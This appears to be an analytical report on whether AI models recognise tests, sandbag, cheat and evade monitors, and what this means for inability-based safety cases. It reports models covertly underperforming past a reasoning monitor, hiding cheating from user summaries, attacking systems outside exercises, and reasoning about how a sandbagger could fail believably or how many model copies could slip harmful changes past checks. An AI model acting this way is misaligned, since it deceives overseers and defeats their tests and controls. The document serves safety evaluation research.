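Whether a model classes a conversation as a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two tests that imitate practical work. It classed almost none of them as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversations, but about nine in ten when asked where the conversations came from. Li and colleagues therefore chose the most effective questions for each model separately.

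They also found that models judge a conversation partly by which AI system took part in it. All the models compared rated conversations with Claude as more like ordinary use. If Claude appeared in most of the real transcripts but few of the tests, a model could score well just by recognising Claude's style.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspicious. This won't affect the score if the model becomes equally suspicious of tests and real conversations, because the score depends only on how the model ranks them. A bigger problem is that the model may not answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say that nobody has checked this. They treat the result as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But they chose not to train the models on the task, to avoid overestimating the ability, although in a safety case it would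 be safer to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so testers can also count how often it mentions a test. This shows what a model notices without being asked, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down.

In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims covertly, and ran it through a set of tests. It mentioned being tested in 0 to 1 percent of episodes, while the original model and a comparison model did so in 6 to 23 percent. A tester who took silence about testing as a good sign would therefore have trusted the scheming model over the other two. A separate count by the researchers also found that the scheming model almost never mentioned being tested, but it excluded remarks about a reviewer inside the scenario, so the model may still have thought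 about who was watching it.

The remaining method is to record the model's internal activity on tests and on real conversations, then train a simple program to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues cite a study that did this successfully with Llama 3.3, whose internals anyone can inspect. Outside testers usually can't do this with commercial models. The program may also be detecting a feature that often accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting, whether or not the model has inferred from it that it is being tested.

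Anthropic used internal readings on its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's findings, reports signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. It also breaks the results down by turn, meaning each time the model responded:

| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
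| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Leaving out the unclear cases, a tester who read only the model's words would have missed about six in seven of the turns with signs of awareness. But the internal readings missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model said outright that it might be in a test, so neither method can serve as the standard for judging the other.

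### How often recent models notice

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of an experimental OpenAI model from one long training run. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the share of cases in which the model said it was in a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The count excluded vague remarks such as "this might be a simulation". The increase came from ordinary training to solve problems, since the run contained no safety training.

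Newer models mention being tested more often. In Apollo Research's tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, Astra said it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo Research, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that because Astra so often mentioned being tested, its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

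The rate was much lower in a more realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work and had Astra continue them, with another AI model simulating the computer's responses. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these sessions, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8 percent. In the original sessions, which involved several models, the rate was 0.76 percent. Those sessions were real work, so this gives a rough idea of how often models suspect a test when there isn't one.

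Anthropic and Google report similar trends. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also called the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and noted that this model doesn't always put its awareness into words. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, describes the model's awareness of being tested as much higher than before, with conflicting evidence about the effect of that awareness. The trend seems to have continued at OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

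### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can infer that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore counts "metagaming" separately from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI uses another AI model to sort the cases and admits that reading a model's reasoning can't prove what caused its behaviour.

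When Gemini 4 Argon was considering whether to tamper with a piece of software, it reasoned that if it did so, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." It decided against tampering. That was the right decision, but the reason might not apply if the model did not expect researchers to see what it did.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated security exercises in which the internet appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered whether the setting was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly inferred that nothing was real, the result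 would be weaker evidence of danger. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the permitted limits.

In 2026, researchers tried to measure the effect of awareness of being tested directly. They gave models a memo describing the situation as either an evaluation or real use, then a chance to misbehave covertly. The models behaved about the same in both conditions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, also found almost no scheming in similar experiments.

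A faulty detector nearly led the group to a different conclusion. It counted an empty file as a violation before the model had done anything, which made OpenAI's o1 seem to misbehave far more when it inferred that it was not being tested. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms. The detector also undercounted how often Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a harmful plan. It registered a response in only 12 percent of runs because it counted only secret actions, and the model had objected openly in the other 88 percent.

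Better detectors wouldn't fully answer the question. If models almost never misbehave in either condition, the experiment can't show what a model with a strong reason to misbehave would do. The memo also told the models which situation they were in, so they didn't have to infer it. Models told that they were in real use may not have believed it.

Another approach is to suppress the signs inside a model that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the company's findings, reports that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Most other results barely changed. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly safer than it was. But Anthropic says the model may spot suspicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests.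 If so, it would do the same in real use, and the tests were accurate.

Similar doubts apply to training that makes a model behave well in tests. Hobbhahn describes training OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, which cut covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in a varied set of new scenarios. The model might have learned to be honest in general, or only when it suspects that its honesty is being tested. After the training, its mentions of being tested roughly doubled, to about 5 percent. Hobbhahn thinks awareness of being tested very likely explains only part of the improvement. The numbers fit that view, although the model may have recognised many more tests than it mentioned.

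### Sandbagging

The results so far mostly concern propensity. In a capability evaluation, the main worry is that a model will recognise the test and deliberately do badly. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could be prompted to do poorly on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing well on general ones.

Apollo Research found that models sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, even when testers have given them no goal to protect. In one of its scenarios, a high score would lead developers to train an ability out of the model, and several models underperformed to avoid this.

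In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest between two teams to test whether models trained to underperform can be detected. One team prepared several models, some of which it had trained to underperform in certain conditions, and the other team couldn't reliably identify them. A model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gives answers that a weaker model might have given, so the answers alone don't reveal that it is underperforming.

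OpenAI tried the same thing with its newer models. It told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 percent to 68.9 percent. It also told them to hide this from a monitor, another AI model that read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor caught nearly every case from Sol but fewer than 11 percent of those from Astra. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

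Astra did this because it was told to, so the experiment shows an ability and not a tendency. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but didn't tell it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well on the dangerous-knowledge test as when Astra didn't know about the monitor.

Monitoring also becomes harder as models need to write out less of their reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

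### Training as a way to reveal ability

Testers may be able to remove sandbagging even if they can't recognise it. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a capability evaluation is much more trustworthy if the testers train the model on the task. Training adjusts the model towards whatever produces correct answers. If the model already has the ability, using it is usually the easiest way to improve, so even a sandbagging model should start to succeed.

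The UK contest supported this. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a minor problem for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because only the higher score matters for that purpose.

Training can fail to reveal an ability for several reasons. Hubinger's main exception is a model that understands its own training well enough to interfere with it. A simpler failure occurs in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of the model's attempts succeed. If the model never seriously attempts a task, there is no success to strengthen. Testers can avoid this by supplying correct examples, but only if they know the answers. A model might also learn to do its best on the training tasks but not on tasks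 that look different.

Too much training causes the opposite problem, because it can teach a model an ability it didn't have. The amount of training needed helps show whether this happened. A model that solves new puzzles after one example almost certainly had the ability already, but one that needs a million examples may have learned it from them.

Puzzles about binary files suit this method well. A tester can invent thousands of rules, train the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. Facts about a model's own situation are harder to use. The tester could train a model to tell tests from real conversations, but that would make it better at recognising tests, so it would be sensible to train only a copy that nobody will use for anything else.

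### When a model cheats

A model that works out how a test is scored may also try to score above its ability. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

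These three figures describe the same model, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving out the cheated tasks can also distort the result if the model cheats mostly on the hard ones.

Sol's own reports couldn't resolve this. Forkast, a news site, reported that in its private reasoning Sol often described its strategies as cheating, but played them down in its summaries for users or left them out.

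In a smaller case, rerunning the affected tasks showed that a model could solve most of them without leaked answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model worked out it was taking BrowseComp, a published test of finding obscure facts online, and obtained the answers. When Anthropic rechecked a version of the test in which several copies of the model worked together, it found 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 as failures would have underestimated the model's ability.

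### When recognising the test is the skill under test

Sandbagging could spoil any capability evaluation, but it is a particular problem for tests of reasoning about hidden facts. Skill at drawing conclusions from scattered clues also helps a model notice that it is being tested, which skill at chemistry, for example, does not. The models most likely to recognise such a test, and so be able to fail it on purpose, are therefore the ones with the ability the testers are looking for.

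Two models might fail to explain a binary file for very different reasons. One can't find the rule. The other finds it, infers that only a tester would send an AI system an unexplained file, and deliberately gives a wrong answer. A tester might try to tell them apart by checking separately whether each model can recognise tests, but that check also tests reasoning about a hidden fact, so the second model could deliberately fail it too.

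A model doesn't need to recognise tests perfectly to hide an ability from testers. Suppose it holds back whenever it has the slightest suspicion that it is being tested, which happens in 99 percent of tests and 70 percent of real conversations. Its full ability would then appear in only 1 percent of tests but 30 percent of real conversations. A developer could look for this by comparing test scores with the quality of the model's ordinary work. For example, if the model easily recovered data from a customer's old file in an undocumented format but failed simpler puzzles in the laboratory, the developer would have reason to doubt the laboratory result.

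Models can also recognize tests from familiar cues, such as neatly formatted multiple-choice questions, which weakens the link between recognizing a test and inferring hidden facts. A model that is poor at finding unfamiliar rules could still sandbag on a subject it knows well. Removing these cues would make recognition depend more on inference, which would help with weaker models but not with the strongest.

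Testers can make deception harder by using a graded series of puzzles. A sandbagging model has to fail in a believable pattern, because solving the hard puzzles and failing the easy ones would look odd. It therefore has to estimate which puzzles a weaker model would find difficult, and stay consistent across sessions even if it has no memory of the earlier ones. Many models would make mistakes in doing this, but one that was good enough at inferring what its testers expected might not.

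## When does a low score count as evidence of safety?

A developer who makes an inability argument claims that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm would require. A mother relies on the same reasoning when she keeps her pills in a bottle with a child-resistant cap, which should protect her son even if he wants to open it. A low score supports the argument only if the system really lacks the ability and didn't just fail to use it during the test, as the boy might if he lost interest in the cap. There must also be no way to cause the harm without that ability, and the developer has to repeat the test as the system becomes more capable.

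The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to find out the system's goals, which are much harder to test than its abilities. But an AI system might fail the test on purpose, which is a problem the mother probably doesn't face.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Phuong and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, made the clearest argument of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They considered a model that employees use inside the company and that covertly pursues aims of its own by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The argument has four steps:

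1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. A model with both abilities would do well on tests of both.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do well on tests of both.
4. It therefore lacks at least one of the abilities and could not cause severe harm covertly.

The 11 situational awareness tests require reasoning about hidden facts. In many of them, something about the model's own setup stops it from finishing a task, and the model isn't told what. For example, it may have to write a long answer when a setting allows only very short ones. Before it can deal with this limit, it has to notice the limit and find its source. In the five stealth tests, the model must reach a goal without making an overseer suspicious.

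The models passed 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 2 of the 5 stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues consider the argument to hold if a model passes fewer than 80 percent of the tests in either set. One missing ability is enough, so the argument would fail only if a model passed at least 9 situational awareness tests and at least 4 stealth tests.

### Does severe harm require both abilities?

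No test score can show that an ability is necessary for harm. Phuong and colleagues argued that stealth is necessary by comparing the model to an employee. They said that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of skill.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives examples of people who caused severe harm without needing to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. In both cases, people had access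 to systems that could do great damage quickly, and the ordinary checks failed.

Only the CrowdStrike outage was severe by the reviewers' definition, which starts at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents, while Phuong and colleagues were concerned with deliberate sabotage. A saboteur has to find a flaw that the checks will miss, which takes more skill than making an honest mistake. But it may not take the stealth of the most skilled humans, since ordinary programmers often get flaws past their colleagues without trying. And a model whose single change had crashed millions of computers would not need to stay hidden afterwards. The premise is therefore doubtful wherever one change can do that much damage.

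The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. The reviewers point out that AI systems work faster than people, may all fail in the same way, and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful change past the company's checks. If they all try independently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A company with 1,000 employees rarely has more than a few who want to sabotage it, whereas copies of one model would probably all have the same aims. The failed attempts might alert the company, but perhaps not before one had succeeded.

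Phuong and colleagues cite two earlier works as evidence that experts consider situational awareness necessary. The reviewers found that these works support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The reviewers also note that a model could cause severe harm through ordinary unreliability, which requires neither ability. This doesn't refute an argument about covert sabotage, but it means that a model that can't scheme could still be unsafe.

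A company could test the premise about stealth by asking some of its ordinary engineers to try to get harmless, marked changes past its usual checks. If they often succeeded, a model would not need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do the same, and the argument would fail at that company no matter how low the model scored on its tests.

The premise is easier to defend for some other kinds of harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that cover the type of knowledge, though not everything, a model would need to help someone cause harm. A model probably couldn't teach a procedure it doesn't know, whereas it could plausibly do damage without hiding it very well.

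### Are the tests hard enough, and close enough to real use?

Even if both abilities are necessary, the 80 percent threshold could be wrong, because counting passed tests gives every test equal weight. If a real act of sabotage depended on only one of the 11 skills in the suite, a model that passed that test and failed the other ten would score 9 percent and might still be dangerous. If sabotage required all 11 skills, a threshold of 80 percent would be cautious. To find out which case applies, the developer has to know which tests correspond to steps in a real act of sabotage.

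The amount of stealth a model needs also depends on how closely people watch it, and if nobody checks its work, it needs none. The reviewers therefore suspected that the safety case mixed arguments about what the model can't do with arguments about how well the company controls it. They complained that it didn't specify the company's oversight measures. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model would need more or less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

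Human results help show whether the tests are too hard. If most people fail a test but some of them could commit the sabotage, a model's failure is weak evidence that it couldn't. Some of the human comparison groups in the paper had as few as five people. Even if all five pass a test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate among similar people extends down to 48 percent, so about half of them might still fail.

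The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If a model fails a test 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be about 7 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts 2.7 percent of the time. Such rare successes are a bigger concern for situational awareness than for stealth, because a model that fails at stealth may get caught the first time, while a model trying to work out how its own setup limits it can usually fail without anyone noticing. With a 7 percent chance each time, it would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts.

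Phuong and colleagues also put more effort into eliciting the best performance from Gemini than from other companies' models, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability for those models. Even for Gemini, the effort covered only the tools and prompts available at the time. An employee who later connects the model to a better memory or a new search tool might bring out an ability that the tests missed.

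Real use may also provide more clues than the tests. A coding assistant might read thousands of internal messages, including some about who checks its work. Lermen and colleagues' system for matching Reddit profiles did far better when the profiles had more films in common. Similarly, a model might fail to infer a fact about its oversight from three clues but succeed with three hundred. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it was unclear whether the safety case covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

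The reviewers rated the results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably good at these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

### How sandbagging limits the evidence

The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying. To see how much this could matter, suppose a developer tests whether a system can work out when nobody is checking its work. Say, for illustration, that a system without this ability scores low 95 percent of the time, and a system with it scores low 10 percent of the time if it tries. If the system is trying, a low score is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely when the ability is absent as when it is present. A developer who had thought both equally likely would then be about 90 percent sure that the ability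 is absent.

Now suppose that a system with the ability would sandbag with probability *s*. It could score low either because it sandbagged or because it tried and had bad luck. The likelihood ratio becomes

0.95 / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.10]

| Probability that an able system sandbags | Likelihood ratio of a low score | Chance that the ability is absent, starting from even odds | Ratio if the test never missed an able system that tried |
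|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 90% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 83% | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 72% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% | 1.06 |

With a sandbagging probability of 0.9, the low score is almost worthless as evidence. The last column shows that a better test would hardly help. Even if the test revealed the ability of every system that tried, the ratio couldn't exceed 0.95/*s*. If every system without the ability also scored low, the limit would rise only to 1/*s*.

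Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't remove this limit, because a system that deliberately fails one will probably fail the others. If *s* is 0.3 and the system scores low on two tests that are otherwise independent, the ratio rises from 2.6 to 2.9. A third low score lowers it to 2.85, because a system without the ability would sometimes do well on one of the three by luck.

Reducing the chance of successful sandbagging helps much more. If training stopped two thirds of able sandbaggers from holding back, *s* would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 and the ratio would almost double, from 2.6 to 5.0. The UK AI Security Institute's contest suggests that such training sometimes works, though a model that chose on its own to underperform might respond differently from one that researchers had trained to do so.

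Nobody knows the right value of *s* for a real model, and it depends on the model's aims. This makes the argument much less attractive, because the developer hoped to avoid questions about those aims. Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm *even if it was misaligned*, so the relevant value of *s* is the probability that a misaligned model would sandbag. That probability is presumably higher than for models in general, since a misaligned model would have more to gain from looking harmless.

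Sandbagging also takes ability. To fail strategically, a model has to realise that it is being tested and that a high score would have consequences it doesn't want. A model that shows no sign of this understanding in thousands of ordinary conversations probably isn't sandbagging, even if it is misaligned. That is a good reason to accept low scores from weak models as evidence of safety, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at recognising tests, which Google DeepMind's later results show is happening.

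### What later models scored

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. Its report refers to five stealth tests in one place and four in another. The difference matters if the 80 percent threshold still applies, because a model that failed one test would reach it if there were five tests but not if there were four.

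Gemini 3 Pro also scored much lower than the older Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth test. The drop could have an innocent explanation, such as a prompt that suited the older models better, or Gemini 3 Pro may have recognised the test and behaved differently. A tester can't tell which from the score alone, so an unexpected drop is a reason to repeat the test with better elicitation before counting the low score as evidence of safety.

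Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind concluded from the model's low scores that it wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness, and that this propensity was therefore very unlikely to cause severe harm. Because the evidence about propensity was unfavorable, the company's safety argument depended mainly on the model's inability. That evidence should also have made the company less confident in the low scores, since a model that sometimes deceives strategically is more likely than an honest one to sandbag.

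Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100 percent on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had passed consistently. Results on the other tests were uneven, and the model's stealth was similar to its predecessor's. The company concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold, the level at which a later model might soon become dangerous. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a mode that uses more computing power for reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from better elicitation rather than a better model. In either case, someone who had relied on the November scores would have underestimated what the company's models could do in February.

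Outsiders couldn't examine the results closely, because the company published only a short summary for this model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that the company had run its safety tests but "we don't get details". Without the scores on the remaining eight tests, a reader can't tell how far the model was from the threshold.

These changes affect how long a low score remains useful. Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to hold for immediate successors within four months. Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption more generally, which it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the dangerous level. The assumption allows for some improvement, but the company has to guess how much. The reviewers add that situational awareness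 and planning make products more useful. An assistant is better, for example, if it notices why its answers keep getting cut off. The company is therefore trying to improve some of the same abilities that it relies on its models lacking.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind applied Gemini 3.1 Pro's results to a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the new model was very good at coding and at working as an agent, but had no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risks. The company therefore considered it unlikely to reach any dangerous level, and reported additional testing only for cybersecurity. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the new model is weaker in the relevant ways. But skill at working as an agent could easily make a model better at finding out what limits it, so the company's description gives some reason to repeat the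 situational awareness tests.

By August, situational awareness had improved again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the situational awareness tests and similar on the stealth tests. The company found that the model could tell when it was in a testing environment but could not get around the restrictions there, and concluded that it had not reached the level at which the company applies extra precautions for misalignment.

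As situational awareness improves and stealth does not, the argument depends increasingly on only four or five stealth tests. The reviewers also specifically disputed the premise that harm requires stealth at the level of top humans. Better situational awareness also makes a poor stealth score less informative, because a model that detects it is being tested meets one of the requirements for sandbagging. The score may still be accurate. Google DeepMind would have a stronger case if it trained an isolated copy of the model on similar stealth tasks and found that it still did badly.

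A test can also become too easy to support an inability argument. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. It completed none, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. Adding these challenges was sensible because they are more realistic. But a developer who writes a harder test whenever a model passes the old one will always have a low score to report. The developer should decide before running the new test what result would show that the model is dangerous.

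### How developers and regulators use these tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes inability the usual reason for accepting a model. If a model reaches none of the capability levels the company watches for, the company considers the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra precautions, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

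Above that level, the company no longer relies on inability alone. It periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering what the model tends to do and how well the company's defences would work against it. If the risk from using the model internally is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk work. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The framework requires a decision to accept the risk before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, but not before it continues developing the model.

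Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has classified this level as *tracked*, its term for risks of significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) presents tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. In November 2025, the company used almost the same definition for a *critical* level, its term for abilities that could lead to severe harm. At that time, it treated the whole approach as exploratory and had set no explicit rules for accepting the risk.

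The change gave the stealth and situational awareness tests a definite role in the company's decisions. But a model that reaches a tracked level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk, not the safety case required at a critical level. The framework also sets alert thresholds for critical levels only, although the company still tests how close a model is to the tracked ones. Early warning is especially important for a developer that expects its models to become more situationally aware every few months.

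Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* makes claims about both the inability and the propensity of its model Claude Opus 4. On inability, it claims that the model is unreliable at highly complex tasks and weak at deception in complex tasks. On propensity, it claims that the model has no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic tested the model's deception in several ways, including whether it could sandbag on research tasks, but added that it lacked high confidence in how well it had elicited these abilities.

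Combining claims in this way makes the argument depend less on any one of them. If the model turned out to be better at deception than the tests suggested, Anthropic could still argue that the model had no reason to deceive anyone. But the claims are not independent, because a model that was very good at deception could distort the evidence for all three. Anthropic's report discusses this possibility for each claim.

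OpenAI would find it hard to make an inability argument about GPT-6 Astra, because its monitor usually missed Astra's covert sandbagging. The company had already recognised the general problem in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. That version listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research, but it set capability thresholds only for other risks, such as cybersecurity.

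Besides its rules on elicitation and sandbagging, the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for abilities that the tests missed and for improvements after the assessment. A margin helps when the tests underestimate a model by accident. If testers usually miss about a tenth of what a model can do, the developer can set its threshold that much lower. But a sandbagging model could deliberately score below almost any threshold. A wider margin doesn't show whether the model is trying, so the developer needs other evidence of that.

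No developer seems to have announced that it has entirely stopped using inability arguments for its newest models. Google DeepMind was still using one for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and its framework describes what the company would do if the argument failed. To rely on a low stealth score from Gemini 4 Argon, which is more test-aware, the company will first need good evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

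## Does a high score show that a system is dangerous or hard to confine?

A high score at least can't be the result of sandbagging. But even when testers have confirmed that a model can work out some hidden facts, they don't know whether it would use this skill to do harm, what it could reach if it tried, or how well it can act on what it infers.

A model's propensity to cause harm can change greatly while its ability stays about the same. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during the same kind of exercise. It found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The drop may not always be that large, and OpenAI designed the test itself. But the model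 could presumably infer about as much in either setting, so a test of inference would not have predicted the difference.

The harm a system can do depends as much on its access as on its score. A model that can change a bank's live software could do far more damage than one with the same score that only sorts customer complaints. Acting on an inference also takes other skills. A model might work out from a few emails which engineer approves changes to a system, but it would still have to write a harmful change that she would approve.

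According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an unofficial summary of a METR report, METR concluded that AI agents working inside four leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations without permission. METR also concluded that the agents lacked the means to keep those operations running if people actively tried to shut them down. Skill at reasoning about hidden facts would be one part of the means.

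### What does the score add to a measure of general ability?

Any capable model might score high on a test of hidden facts, in which case a developer would learn little from the test beyond what ordinary benchmarks already show. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used correlations to look for this problem in safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

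The method combines the scores of many chat models on several tests of general ability into one number per model, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). It then calculates how closely the scores on a safety benchmark follow this number across the models. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many safety benchmarks. They point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Marking the answers at random would give a correlation close to zero.

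Suppose a tester applies this method to a set of hidden-fact puzzles and finds that puzzle scores correlate with general ability at 0.9. General ability then explains 81 percent of the variance in puzzle scores (0.9 squared). Some of the other 19 percent is chance rather than skill at inference. If two runs of the puzzles correlate at 0.9, about 10 percent of the variance is noise, which leaves only 9 percent for anything specific to hidden facts.

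The correlation between a test's scores and general ability depends on which models the tester compares. Almost any two tests will correlate strongly across a sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones. Suppose general ability explains 81 of the 100 units of variance in a test's scores across the whole sample, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the newest models differ in general ability only a third as much as the whole sample does, measured by standard deviation, the variance that general ability explains shrinks to a ninth, from 81 units to 9, while the other 19 units stay the same. General ability then explains 9/28 of the variance, or 32 percent, and the correlation falls to 0.57. A developer comparing this year's leading models could therefore learn quite a lot from a test that looked redundant across all models.

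In newer analyses, one common factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, but estimates of its share differ. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that put the share at 65.6 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 percent for 19 models on five. In people, a common factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence test scores.

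Some of the disagreement comes from the statistical method. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the variance, but notes that this component absorbs noise from individual benchmarks as well as the ability they share. Even with five unrelated benchmarks, it would explain 20 percent. Factor analysis counts only the variance the benchmarks share. But this difference can't explain much of the 90 percent figure. For the first component to explain 90 percent of the variance in five equally correlated benchmarks, the correlation between each pair would have to be 0.875, and factor analysis would still give 87.5 percent. The choice of models and benchmarks probably matters more.

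A large common factor also doesn't mean that every pair of tests is strongly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge. An analysis of 29 older models, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, separated comprehension from reasoning and found a correlation of 0.51 between them.

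To find out whether a test of hidden facts measures more than general ability, the tester has to calculate how closely the test's scores correlate with general ability, preferably among models of similar strength. A model that scores much higher than its general ability predicts deserves a closer look. If its score is close to the prediction, the developer has mainly learned that the model is generally capable.

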